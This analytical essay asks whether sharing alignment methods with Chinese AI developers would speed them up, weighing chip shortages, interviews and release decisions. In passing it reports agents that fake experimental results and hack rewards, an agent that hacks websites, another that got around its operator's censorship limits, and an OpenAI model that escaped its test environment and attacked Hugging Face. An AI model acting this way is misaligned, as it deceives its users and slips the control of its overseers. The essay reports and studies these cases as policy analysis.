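These reports show that Chinese developers treat one alignment problem as an engineering fault that reduces performance. They work on it without outside help and publish what they find. A leader with a better remedy could still speed them up. American developers may have one, since *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that their newest models cheat far less.

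### Which methods would speed up a laggard

The effect of sharing depends on what the method does for the product as well as on whether the laggard is waiting.

| Effect of the method | Example | If the laggard deploys regardless | If the laggard is waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| More useful systems | training agents not to fake results | more customers, wider use | the same, and perhaps a shorter wait |
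| Less danger, no visible improvement | watching agents for rare acts of sabotage | little change, and it may not adopt the method | a shorter wait |
| Better knowledge of the danger | testing whether a model evades its operators | little change, unless the result alarms it | a longer or shorter wait, depending on the result |

Alignment methods that only reduce danger do the least to speed up a trailing power that would deploy its systems regardless. They may also do the least to make those systems safer, because the trailing power has no commercial reason to pay for them. The leader could make adoption more likely by sharing versions that are cheap to run. A method that improves the product is much more likely to be adopted, but the improvement also makes the method more likely to increase deployment.

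Testing is the area most likely to slow a trailing power. Sheehan considers shared approaches to testing among the most valuable possible results of talks between the United States and China, such as tests for whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade a human operator's control. But working out how to test for an ability can be close to working out how to build it. Sheehan suggests that the two sides discuss testing in more general terms if a direct technical exchange seems too risky.

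Sheehan's hypothetical technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable belongs in the table's first row, though the 2 percent may greatly understate how much more useful the model becomes. Suppose a task takes an agent 50 steps, and at each step there is a 2 percent chance that it fakes something and ruins the result. It then completes the task honestly 36 percent of the time. If a shared method cuts the faking by a quarter, to 1.5 percent per step, the agent completes the task honestly 47 percent of the time. The customer gets 29 percent more finished work from the same number of attempts. On a test of single steps, the score would rise only from 98 to 98.5 percent.

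Use could grow by more or less than 29 percent. A customer who needs an agent to succeed nine times out of ten would buy neither version, while one who was almost convinced might go from using no agents to using hundreds. Anyone monitoring the balance between safety and capability, as Sheehan recommends, would therefore have to measure both performance on long tasks and how many customers start using the system.

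### Aschenbrenner's case for a gate

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's alignment team, argued in 2023 that alignment could become the binding constraint on deploying artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. He expected the public to react as it had to covid, when indifference gave way to lockdown within a few weeks. Governments, company boards and employees would then refuse to accept a system with, say, a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity. Deployment would require an alignment solution clear enough to produce a consensus that the system was safe, not just the developer's own belief that it was.

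A second part of the argument doesn't depend on a risk of extinction. Current alignment methods rely on human supervision, and people can't supervise work they don't understand, such as 100,000 lines of complicated code. Aschenbrenner doubted that a company could deploy a system across the economy without a reliable way to stop it from breaking the law.

AI systems have so far come into use without a convincing solution to alignment. In July 2026 Sheehan wrote that even the world's leading AI scientists don't know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. In May 2026 *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the independent model tester Concordia AI, reported that misuse safeguards were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. Yet Vaid describes cooperating AI agents as pervasive in fields from scientific research to finance. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic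 in July 2026 were a partial exception, but they largely ended without anybody having solved alignment.

This record counts against a gate for the systems of the past three years, but Aschenbrenner was writing about systems that surpass people, and an accident can suddenly alarm the public. The argument also concerned American developers. Most of the pressures it relies on, such as newspapers, opinion polls and nervous boards, are weaker or work differently in China, so it gives less reason to expect a gate there.

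If public alarm holds the trailing power back, that power needs an alignment solution that persuades people, and a solution that works might not persuade them. A persuasive but faulty method would remove this barrier but leave the danger unchanged.

### Did alignment research speed up AI?

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks alignment methods have already sped up AI by making it attractive to customers, investors and governments. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023), he calls practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He compares ChatGPT with Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to do terrible things, and argues that AI would have stayed a minor news item if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay.

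Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, adds that companies will keep paying for this kind of safety because it sells. Armed forces and intelligence agencies can also adapt the same methods for systems that the public would find far less acceptable. Nielsen is torn over whether to do such work, but doesn't conclude that researchers should stop.

Nielsen's argument, unlike Aschenbrenner's, doesn't require anyone to forbid anything. Even if a laggard deploys every model as soon as it can, a method that makes its models more pleasant and reliable will bring it more users and more money for the next model. Simply dividing laggards into those that wait and those that don't leaves out this effect.

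Paul Christiano, a pioneer of human-feedback training, disputes that the effect was large. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) argues that other developers would have adopted the method anyway and that cruder techniques could fix most of the same obvious problems. Training a model to imitate good answers, for example, works nearly as well. Christiano's "wild guess" was that his early work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He also argued that withholding such methods would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly.

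In the comments on the essay, a critic objected that human-feedback training was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved too, and that ChatGPT's success owed more to its being a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try. OpenAI had released two closely related models, one trained mainly by imitation and the other with human feedback, and Christiano thought the second was only modestly better.

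*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes the claim that others would have made the same advances anyway. It argues that few researchers work at the frontier, so an idea that seems obvious to one of them can go unused for years. It also argues that when progress compounds, a small early step can bring later dangers much closer, and that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own contribution to that progress as small, the contributions would add up.

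Christiano's view has some historical support. By the time Leike wrote about alignment taxes, DeepMind and Anthropic had also built assistants with much the same sequence of training steps. Anthropic is weak evidence because many of its staff came from OpenAI, but DeepMind was a separate company. Still, Christiano's best argument is about only one method. If imitating good dialogues would have made ChatGPT nearly as successful, some training to do what users ask was still essential, and Nielsen would count that as alignment work too.

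Both can therefore be right. An alignment method is worth more than a trailing company gains by being given it, because the company would otherwise find a substitute itself, though perhaps a cruder one and some months later. Christiano's estimate of a few days is a guess at how much his own work sped up the whole field, so it doesn't measure how much a trailing company gains by skipping those months. A ready-made human-feedback system might have saved such a company half a year when ChatGPT appeared, but it would probably save a Chinese developer very little time now.

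### Where a gate could still appear

A chatbot's user can read its answer before acting on it. Developers who use AI agents for AI research lose much of that protection, because the work is hard to judge and there is too much of it to read. A power company that lets an agent run part of its grid also loses much of it, because a mistake may do damage before anyone notices. Reward hacking is also more of a problem when agents do this kind of work. Gui found it mostly on the hardest problems, and Vaid found that it spreads among agents that see each other's work.

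Leike expected developers to accept a high performance tax for AI that does alignment research, since such a system isn't competing for customers. If the alignment work for a new model needed compute worth 1 percent of the model's development cost, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise that to only 11 percent. Delay would be the greater problem, because developers would have to slow down or pause if alignment fell behind capability, and Leike thought coordinating on that would be very difficult.

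A trailing developer might automate AI research even if alignment problems remain unsolved. This research happens inside the company, where customers and often regulators have no say, and a developer that sees its rival automating research has a strong reason to do the same. Operators of critical systems, such as power grids and hospitals, are more likely to wait, because they answer for accidents and gain little from being first.

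AI agents that fake their experimental results could hold back automated research, however willing a company is to take risks. A method that made the agents honest would then directly speed up a trailing company's research, and it might be the most valuable alignment method a leader could give away. It would also save the compute that teams would otherwise use to follow up faked results.

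## Compute shortages as a limit on Chinese developers

An AI agent needs chips to run even if it never fakes a result. Chinese developers have far fewer chips than their American rivals, and some of China's best-known AI researchers say this is the main reason they trail. If they are right, a shared alignment method would often not help a Chinese company launch anything sooner, because the company would have no spare chips.

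### The size of the gap

Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute run from a twentieth to an eighth, partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and gets just over 5 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracks where chips ended up and finds that about 10 percent of AI compute has gone to China since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, and 72 percent to the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the highest share, an eighth, because it includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud. It estimates China's total at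 about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million).

Smuggling is especially hard to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, but the number could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million.

OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. That is about 60 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China, where dozens of developers compete for the chips. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites another estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

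China's largest data centres are also small by American standards, which matters because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They worked out how much power the buildings could use from the size and number of the cooling units, and which chips were probably inside from Huawei's sales. They estimated that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. It is probably one of the largest sites in China, but Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute.

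### Why China can't simply make more chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its newest, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's (880,000 H100-equivalents compared with 23 million).

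The main bottleneck now is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year, and Chinese factories are only beginning to make their own. Huawei is fitting about half of this year's chips with slower memory instead. If it had to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, it could produce around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, hardly more than it makes now. Nvidia would be producing close to 100 million a year by then.

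Huawei's software is a further obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Most Chinese developers prefer Nvidia too. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, over 90 percent were trained on Western hardware. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) concludes that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely for the first and largest stage of training a big model. This conclusion is a best guess, since job advertisements show which skills a company wants but not how many chips it has.

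Much of the Nvidia hardware that Chinese developers use is outside China. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July, practitioners told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) that training the most advanced models still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies used through partners abroad (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Renting gave these companies access to chips they could not legally import. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for this kind of access when it involves large amounts of computing power.

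### Training a new model

A country with a tenth of the world's AI compute can still train a few excellent models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than they affect any single training run. This helps explain how Moonshot came within about three months of the best public American model.

But a start-up can use only the chips it buys or rents. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses its overseas compute entirely. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had hoped to finish training its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and release it by the end of 2026. The new rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

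Both claims come from unnamed sources, and the Moonshot claim is a forecast about a complete cut-off that may never happen. Companies that want Washington to relent also have some reason to exaggerate. Still, this is unusually direct evidence of a binding constraint, because it comes from people familiar with the companies and includes an estimate, in months, of the effect of losing one particular resource.

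### Research experiments

Developers also need chips to try out new ideas before they commit to a large training run. Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that American companies had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. He said the American companies were putting huge amounts of it into research on the next generation of models, while serving customers already took up most of what Chinese companies had. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that speakers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups saw less than a 20 percent chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years. One of them suggested that even this might be "highly optimistic".

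A compute shortage reduces research most because research gets only the compute that customers leave unused. Suppose a Chinese developer has 100 units of compute and its customers use 80, which leaves 20 for research. If customer use grows by a tenth, to 88 units, the compute left for research falls to 12, a drop of 40 percent. Now suppose an American developer has 1,000 units and its customers use 400, five times the Chinese developer's original 80. It has 600 units left for research, 30 times the Chinese developer's original 20, although its total compute is only ten times as large.

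This disadvantage will probably grow as AI does more of the research. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. It argues that compute will increasingly replace staff, since a developer with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once.

Other speakers in Beijing saw the problem differently. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought a Chinese company could lead the world in AI in three to five years. He agreed that China needed better chips but also wanted more businesses to adopt AI and more researchers to take risks on new approaches. Tang Jie of Z.ai warned that the gap might be widening unseen, because American companies keep many of their models private. In eWeek's account, none of them named unsolved alignment problems as an obstacle. This is only weak evidence that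 alignment doesn't hold Chinese developers back, because the speakers were discussing who would build the best models, not what would make a model safe to use.

### Serving customers

Serving a popular model takes far more compute than training it, as ChinaTalk founder Jordan Schneider explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. Serving is also where Huawei's lack of fast memory hurts most, because a model produces its answer one small piece at a time, and the chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory for each piece.

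In April 2026 demand outran supply. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reports that major developers and cloud companies were limiting access and raising prices, largely because of coding assistants. An AI-generated digest that Caixin publishes with the article gives the details for each company:

| Company | What happened |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | cut sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of earlier levels in January, raised prices in February and March, and refunded subscribers in April |
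| Moonshot | overloaded or suspended its paid service for software developers, and repeatedly restricted access to Kimi |
| MiniMax | overloaded or suspended its paid service for software developers |
| DeepSeek | had an outage of nearly 12 hours in late March |
| Alibaba | paused non-essential work in its Qwen unit over the Spring Festival to free compute, and stopped selling its basic coding package in April |
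| ByteDance | switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over the Spring Festival to save chips |

Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, blamed AI agents such as OpenClaw, which process tens or hundreds of times as much text per task.

These companies had finished models and paying customers, but turned some customers away. More chips would have let them deploy more almost immediately. A better alignment method probably would not have, unless it also reduced the compute needed to run the models.

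American companies had to ration too. On 4 April Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use OpenClaw and similar tools with its coding service, because heavy use through those tools made the subscriptions unprofitable. The rationing in China is good evidence that a shortage of chips limited what Chinese companies could sell that spring, but it doesn't show how much worse off they were than the American companies.

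### Can China manage with fewer chips?

Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, one of the contributors to the report from Shanghai, thinks observers exaggerate the importance of the shortage. He calls it "a managed condition rather than a crisis" because Chinese developers have adapted by making models more efficient, linking large numbers of weaker chips and training abroad.

Chinese developers have made real gains in efficiency, several of which Kyle Chan described to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. Many Chinese models use only part of their parameters for each piece of text, which reduces the compute needed to run them. DeepSeek developed a method that takes less compute to work out which parts of a long text are relevant to each other, and Z.ai adopted it. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company,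 performs as well as models three or four times its size. These gains let Chinese developers do more with their chips, but they do not necessarily narrow the gap with American developers, who can also use the many methods that Chinese developers publish.

Huawei tries to make up for its weak chips by linking up to 8,192 of them into one system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Nvidia's current systems link 72. However, Huawei's network can't connect every chip to every other at full speed, so performance depends on keeping most traffic between neighbouring chips. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the Shanghai report, thinks the system could be a "game changer" once leading developers have tested it. He expects its first users to be Huawei itself, state-backed clouds and telecom operators, and Moonshot to keep training its flagship models on Nvidia chips for as long as it can get them.

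Training on Chinese chips shows some signs of becoming practical. Z.ai has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible.

The November rule targets training abroad, which was probably the most important of the three adaptations for the leading start-ups. Graylin wrote four months before the rule, which has since weakened the argument. Graylin also accepts that export controls impose measurable burdens, including the time engineers spend adapting models to Chinese chips. A company can manage a shortage well and still be unable to launch its next model until it finds more compute.

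### Money, talent and distillation

Chinese developers have much less money than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in a single year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. On average, each of the four American companies would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

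A shortage of chips, rather than money, may be holding back the best Chinese developers. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been, in a remark quoted on the forum SemiWiki. DeepSeek is a special case because an investment firm backs it. For other start-ups, shortages of chips and money are hard to separate, since a company that turns away customers for lack of chips also loses the revenue that would pay for more.

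Talent seems to matter less than compute. Wu and colleagues found that American developers ask for 5.5 years of experience on average and Chinese ones for 1.6, but this gap partly reflects a government campaign to get graduates hired. Schneider expects the quality of the two countries' scientists to even out in the medium term. China's talent problem is also partly a result of its chip shortage. Some of its best researchers leave for the United States, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* lists access to more compute among their reasons, along with higher pay and talented colleagues.

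Distilling a stronger model's outputs lets a trailing developer skip some of the expensive work the leader did. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, reports allegations that Moonshot did this improperly with American models while developing Kimi K3. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made distillation harder. An anonymous source told The Business Times that the American companies' safeguards were part of the reason GLM-5.5 missed its planned release in November. This is only one source's account of one model, but it suggests that distillation can make a difference of weeks or months.

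### What the shortage means for sharing alignment methods

Moonshot's reported estimate lets us apply the earlier comparison of chip and alignment dates to a real company. Suppose the release interval is only the time needed to get enough compute for a new model, although in reality it also includes research and engineering. The chips would then be ready in month 6 with overseas access and in month 12 without it. The table shows how many months Moonshot would save if it were given a complete solution to alignment. The dates in the first column are invented.

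| When Moonshot would otherwise accept the model's alignment | Months saved with overseas chips | Months saved without them |
|---|---|---|
| month 4 | 0 | 0 |
| month 8 | 2 | 0 |
| month 14 | 8 | 2 |

Chip controls therefore reduce the risk that the leader will speed up the laggard by sharing alignment methods. Loosening them would increase that risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. If the United States sold chips on that scale, an alignment problem that makes no difference today could start to hold Chinese developers back. After Washington approved H200 sales in late 2025, the Chinese government reportedly urged some companies to pause their purchases and use domestic chips instead, so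 part of the shortage may be Beijing's own choice.

The table treats chips and alignment as separate hurdles. That works for estimating a launch date, but the amount of useful work a system does after launch depends on both the number of chips and how often the system does its job properly. In the earlier example of an agent that sometimes fakes a step, a better method produced 29 percent more finished work. For a company like Z.ai that is already turning customers away, this would be about as good as 29 percent more chips for that kind of work. So a shared method could increase a laggard's deployment even when chips are what limits it, if the method makes the models more productive and takes little compute to run.

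Some important uses also need few chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models reduce the compute needed for effective deployment, so China can use AI across its factories without the most advanced hardware. The same is probably true of many government and military systems. If China's armed forces wanted 10,000 H100-equivalents, that would be less than half a percent of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates the country can use, and the state could presumably take them from other users. While a chip shortage can explain why Moonshot rations Kimi, it can't explain why a general or a power company would hesitate to use an existing model. If they do hesitate, they may be worried about how the model will behave, or they may have reasons unrelated to alignment.

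## What Chinese developers and officials say about safety

Several groups of Western researchers and writers visited Chinese AI companies in 2026 and asked about safety. None of them reported that a company was holding back a finished model because of an unsolved alignment problem. But what people tell visitors is only weak evidence of what they would do, and many of the people they met wanted something from the US government or from the visitors themselves.

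### What developers told their visitors

Alvin Wang Graylin spoke to company leaders, engineers and people close to China's regulators around the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In a report on the conference written with colleagues, Graylin writes that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as obeying rules they already find burdensome, not as a research priority of their own. Graylin's contacts said that regulators mainly understand safety as security and control of information. Loss of control over AI is "largely absent from lab priorities", though some safety institutes pay it more attention. Graylin doesn't name the contacts or say how many there were.

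A group of American and British writers toured about a dozen developers in late April and early May, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. Many of the researchers they met were doctoral students in their twenties. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that technicians at Moonshot told the group AI safety research was "overrated". Kevin Xu writes in Interconnected's *ChinAI mood* (2026) that everyone wanted AI to be safe, but the researchers saw this as the government's job. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, found that far fewer researchers there than in America had opinions about long-term risks.

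These three accounts agree, but they describe the same nine-day trip, so they amount to one set of interviews. The hosts also had reasons to be careful about what they said. One of them told a Beijing newspaper that the visit was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, writes in *Mandate of AI* that she suspects researchers give modest answers to large questions when foreigners might write them down. But calling safety research "overrated" was unlikely to impress Western guests, which makes that remark more believable.

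Nathan Labenz, who hosts an American podcast, got the impression that big, established Chinese companies were more inclined to do safety work than start-ups, perhaps because they had more to lose. He spent two weeks in China in July and reported on the trip in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. He paid for the trip, though Anthropic sponsors the podcast. Senior leaders at one established company insisted that they cared about catastrophic risks, and said that an AI agent sends them a daily report on the American safety debate.

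Developers may also be working on loss of control without calling it that. A developer who trained agents told the touring group that the main challenge was preventing the agent from hacking websites. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the same kind of misbehaviour in July. The developer's team had built its own safety framework, partly from the work of METR, a Western safety research institute. But China Chatbot describes companies under pressure to release agents as quickly as possible, not companies waiting for a solution. When its author tried Tencent's version of the OpenClaw agent in WeChat, the agent tried to get around China's internet censorship to find information. So at least one agent that exceeded its operator's limits had already reached the public, whether or not Tencent knew about the problem.

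### Does a shortage of chips cut safety testing?

Several people told Graylin that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let China have more chips. They argued that companies short of compute have less for testing and are more likely to cut corners. This is plausible, because a chip that runs safety tests can't serve customers or train the next model at the same time.

But people in the industry also wanted Washington to relax its restrictions. They most often asked it to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists, which Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying for. They also asked for access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. The claim that chip controls make AI more dangerous helps their case whether or not it is true. Graylin gives no example of a company skipping a test for lack of chips.

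The spring tour produced some evidence against the claim. China Chatbot found that every company, including those with plenty of compute, had the same habit of leaving safety problems for later. Xu heard that some companies split their chips three to one to one among research, a model's initial training and its later training. Others said they gave about half of all their compute to research. The three-to-one-to-one split leaves out serving customers, so it may cover only the chips reserved for development. Even so, a company that divides 100 development chips this way has 60 for research, and using three of them for safety tests would cut its other research by only a twentieth.

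Moonshot's technicians also connected chips with safety, but they may have meant something different. They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their own models because the company was short of compute. They may have thought that Moonshot lacked the compute for this research, or that its models wouldn't become powerful enough to need it. In the second case, more chips would give them more reason to worry.

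If a chip shortage does lead companies to skip safety tests, that is evidence that alignment problems don't delay their launches, because a company that skips a test to stay on schedule isn't waiting for the result. A shared alignment method would therefore save it almost no time.

### A network of testers without a veto

Paul Triolo attended the same conference and came away more hopeful. Writing alongside Graylin, he describes a growing network of Chinese institutions that study and test advanced models. Some of them belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries.

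The Shanghai AI Laboratory does much of the technical safety work. It trains large models, so its staff know how such models are built and how they fail. It also runs OpenCompass, a collection of hundreds of tests. The lab increasingly treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. Groups in Beijing focus on deciding which dangers to test for, including catastrophic ones.

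Graylin and Triolo can both be right, because Graylin describes the priorities of companies and Triolo describes the institutions growing up around them. Triolo has a reason to emphasise the progress, because he spoke at the conference in favour of international cooperation, which needs capable Chinese partners. But he acknowledges the network's limits. The Shanghai laboratory develops models that compete with the ones it might evaluate. There is little public evidence that it can demand access to another company's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve the model.

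These testers might therefore find that a Chinese model evades its operators' control and still be unable to stop the launch. They would have to persuade the government, which, as Webster points out, can stop a company from publishing a model's parameters.

### Letting the Americans go first

Chinese experts told Webster that Americans would probably encounter loss of control first, which would be one advantage of trailing the US. Webster thinks officials may believe this gives them time to block a dangerous open-weight release, or to allow it with specific precautions. Labenz suspects start-ups reason that if American models with a certain ability have been public for a while without a disaster, a Chinese model with the same ability probably won't cause one either. Both accounts are outsiders' interpretations, not stated policies.

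If this is how they think, Chinese developers have little reason to wait unless something goes badly wrong in the United States. But after a frightening American accident, Beijing might hold back the next Chinese model of similar ability, even if no Chinese system had misbehaved.

China's warning time depends on the size of the gap and on how quickly the Americans discover and disclose the danger. Suppose an American model reaches a dangerous level of ability six months before a Chinese one. If its developer discloses the danger after two months, Beijing has four months to respond. If disclosure takes seven months, a Chinese company may already have published a similar model, which it can't recall. With a gap of only three months, disclosure after two months leaves Beijing just one month, so the strategy becomes riskier as China catches up.

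It also assumes that Chinese systems will fail in the same ways as American ones. That may not be true of robots and other machines. Graylin thinks China is further ahead in using AI in the physical world than many American visitors expect, so Chinese developers could be the first to encounter some failures there.

An American accident wouldn't necessarily persuade people in China to be more cautious, either. In July an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the conference report, notes that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 then helped with the defence, after an American model had refused to. A Chinese official could conclude from this that advanced AI is becoming dangerous, or that the world needs more open Chinese models.

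If a leader shares only the news of an accident, Beijing might decide to delay releases. If the leader also shares a working fix, Beijing could require developers to use it and let releases continue, so deployment would come sooner than if the leader had shared only the news. But if the leader had shared neither, Beijing might never have paused. Compared with silence, sharing both would therefore make Chinese models safer without necessarily making them arrive sooner.

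### Xi's speech and a think tank's ranking

In his keynote speech to the Shanghai conference, Xi (2026) set out four principles for AI. The first was openness, including open source, and the second was to make AI "secure and controllable" and always keep it under human control. Near the end of the speech, he called for better measures against loss of control.

Specialists disagree about what this means. Loke thinks openness is central to all four principles. Webster thinks Xi gave equal weight to openness and control, and that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance them. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. But she finds it unclear whether China's leaders are worried about alignment in AI safety researchers' sense of the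 word. The day before, an essay in the party's main theory journal had given human control a broader meaning that included preserving people's own judgement and power.

Xi was also speaking to foreign governments that China hopes to lead. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of large models as a distant concern while China's models lagged. Now that those models are approaching the frontier, China has more reason to show that it shares other countries' concerns. Lu leaves open whether the change is sincere and whether action will follow.

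Leaders' speeches influence Chinese companies, which study them for signs of what the government wants. But a developer can't tell from a warning about loss of control which test to run or which launch to postpone. China Chatbot's impression was that each company was rushing to do as much as possible before the authorities intervened. If so, companies are waiting for specific orders before slowing down, and a general warning may even encourage them to hurry.

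In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, published a report that ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to *AI Safety in China*, the report gave loss of control over artificial general intelligence a "medium-low priority" because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries got medium priority because they were much more likely, though less severe. The academy still recommended monitoring loss of control and preparing for it.

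Officials who accepted this ranking would be unlikely to delay today's models over loss of control. But the ranking depends on the academy's estimate of how likely loss of control is, made eight months before the American companies disclosed their models' break-ins. More such accidents could raise that estimate and the priority given to the risk. In September 2026, *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had itself flagged loss-of-control risks.

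### Useful products or AGI

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said in October 2025 that Chinese companies and policymakers talked far less than Americans about when AGI would arrive. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Tse says Chinese entrepreneurs are more interested in self-sufficiency, practical applications and profit. The government's August 2025 AI Plus plan for using AI throughout the economy mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence.

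Tse knows the industry well because Concordia helps Chinese companies develop safety frameworks and advises government bodies, but this work also gives Tse a reason to describe both favourably. Tse was also trying to persuade Americans that China takes AI safety seriously, which is easier to believe if China isn't racing towards AGI.

Some later evidence points the other way. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that China's 2026 five-year plan treats AGI as a separate track from general-purpose large models, and that more Chinese scientists now see self-improving AI as a promising route to AGI. Wang notes that the founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all said publicly that they are building towards AGI.

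If Tse is right, most Chinese companies won't wait for someone to make superintelligence safe, because they aren't trying to build it. But the researchers on the spring tour repeatedly defined AGI as AI that could replace them, and such an AI would be able to automate AI research. A company could reach that point by making its coding agents steadily more useful, without ever deciding to pursue superintelligence or prepare for its dangers.

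## What Chinese developers release, delay and alter for safety

Release decisions are better evidence of a developer's concerns than what researchers tell visitors, because a company that holds back or weakens a finished model gives up something it could have sold. Two leading Chinese developers made such sacrifices in 2026 and publicly explained why. Z.ai delayed publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) by two weeks, and Moonshot removed material from a model's training. Both were worried that people would use their models to break into computers, and neither gave misalignment as the reason.

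### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but said it would publish the weights two weeks later, after testing and strengthening the model's controls. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had trained the model in controlled environments to find security flaws. This skill lets defenders repair flaws before criminals find them. But GLM-5.3 also became much better at turning flaws into working attacks. In *GLM-5.3*, the model card that accompanies the weights, Z.ai writes that cyber capability developed "faster than we expected".

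The card gives Z.ai's own test results:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | find known flaws in software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | build working attacks (869 tasks) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

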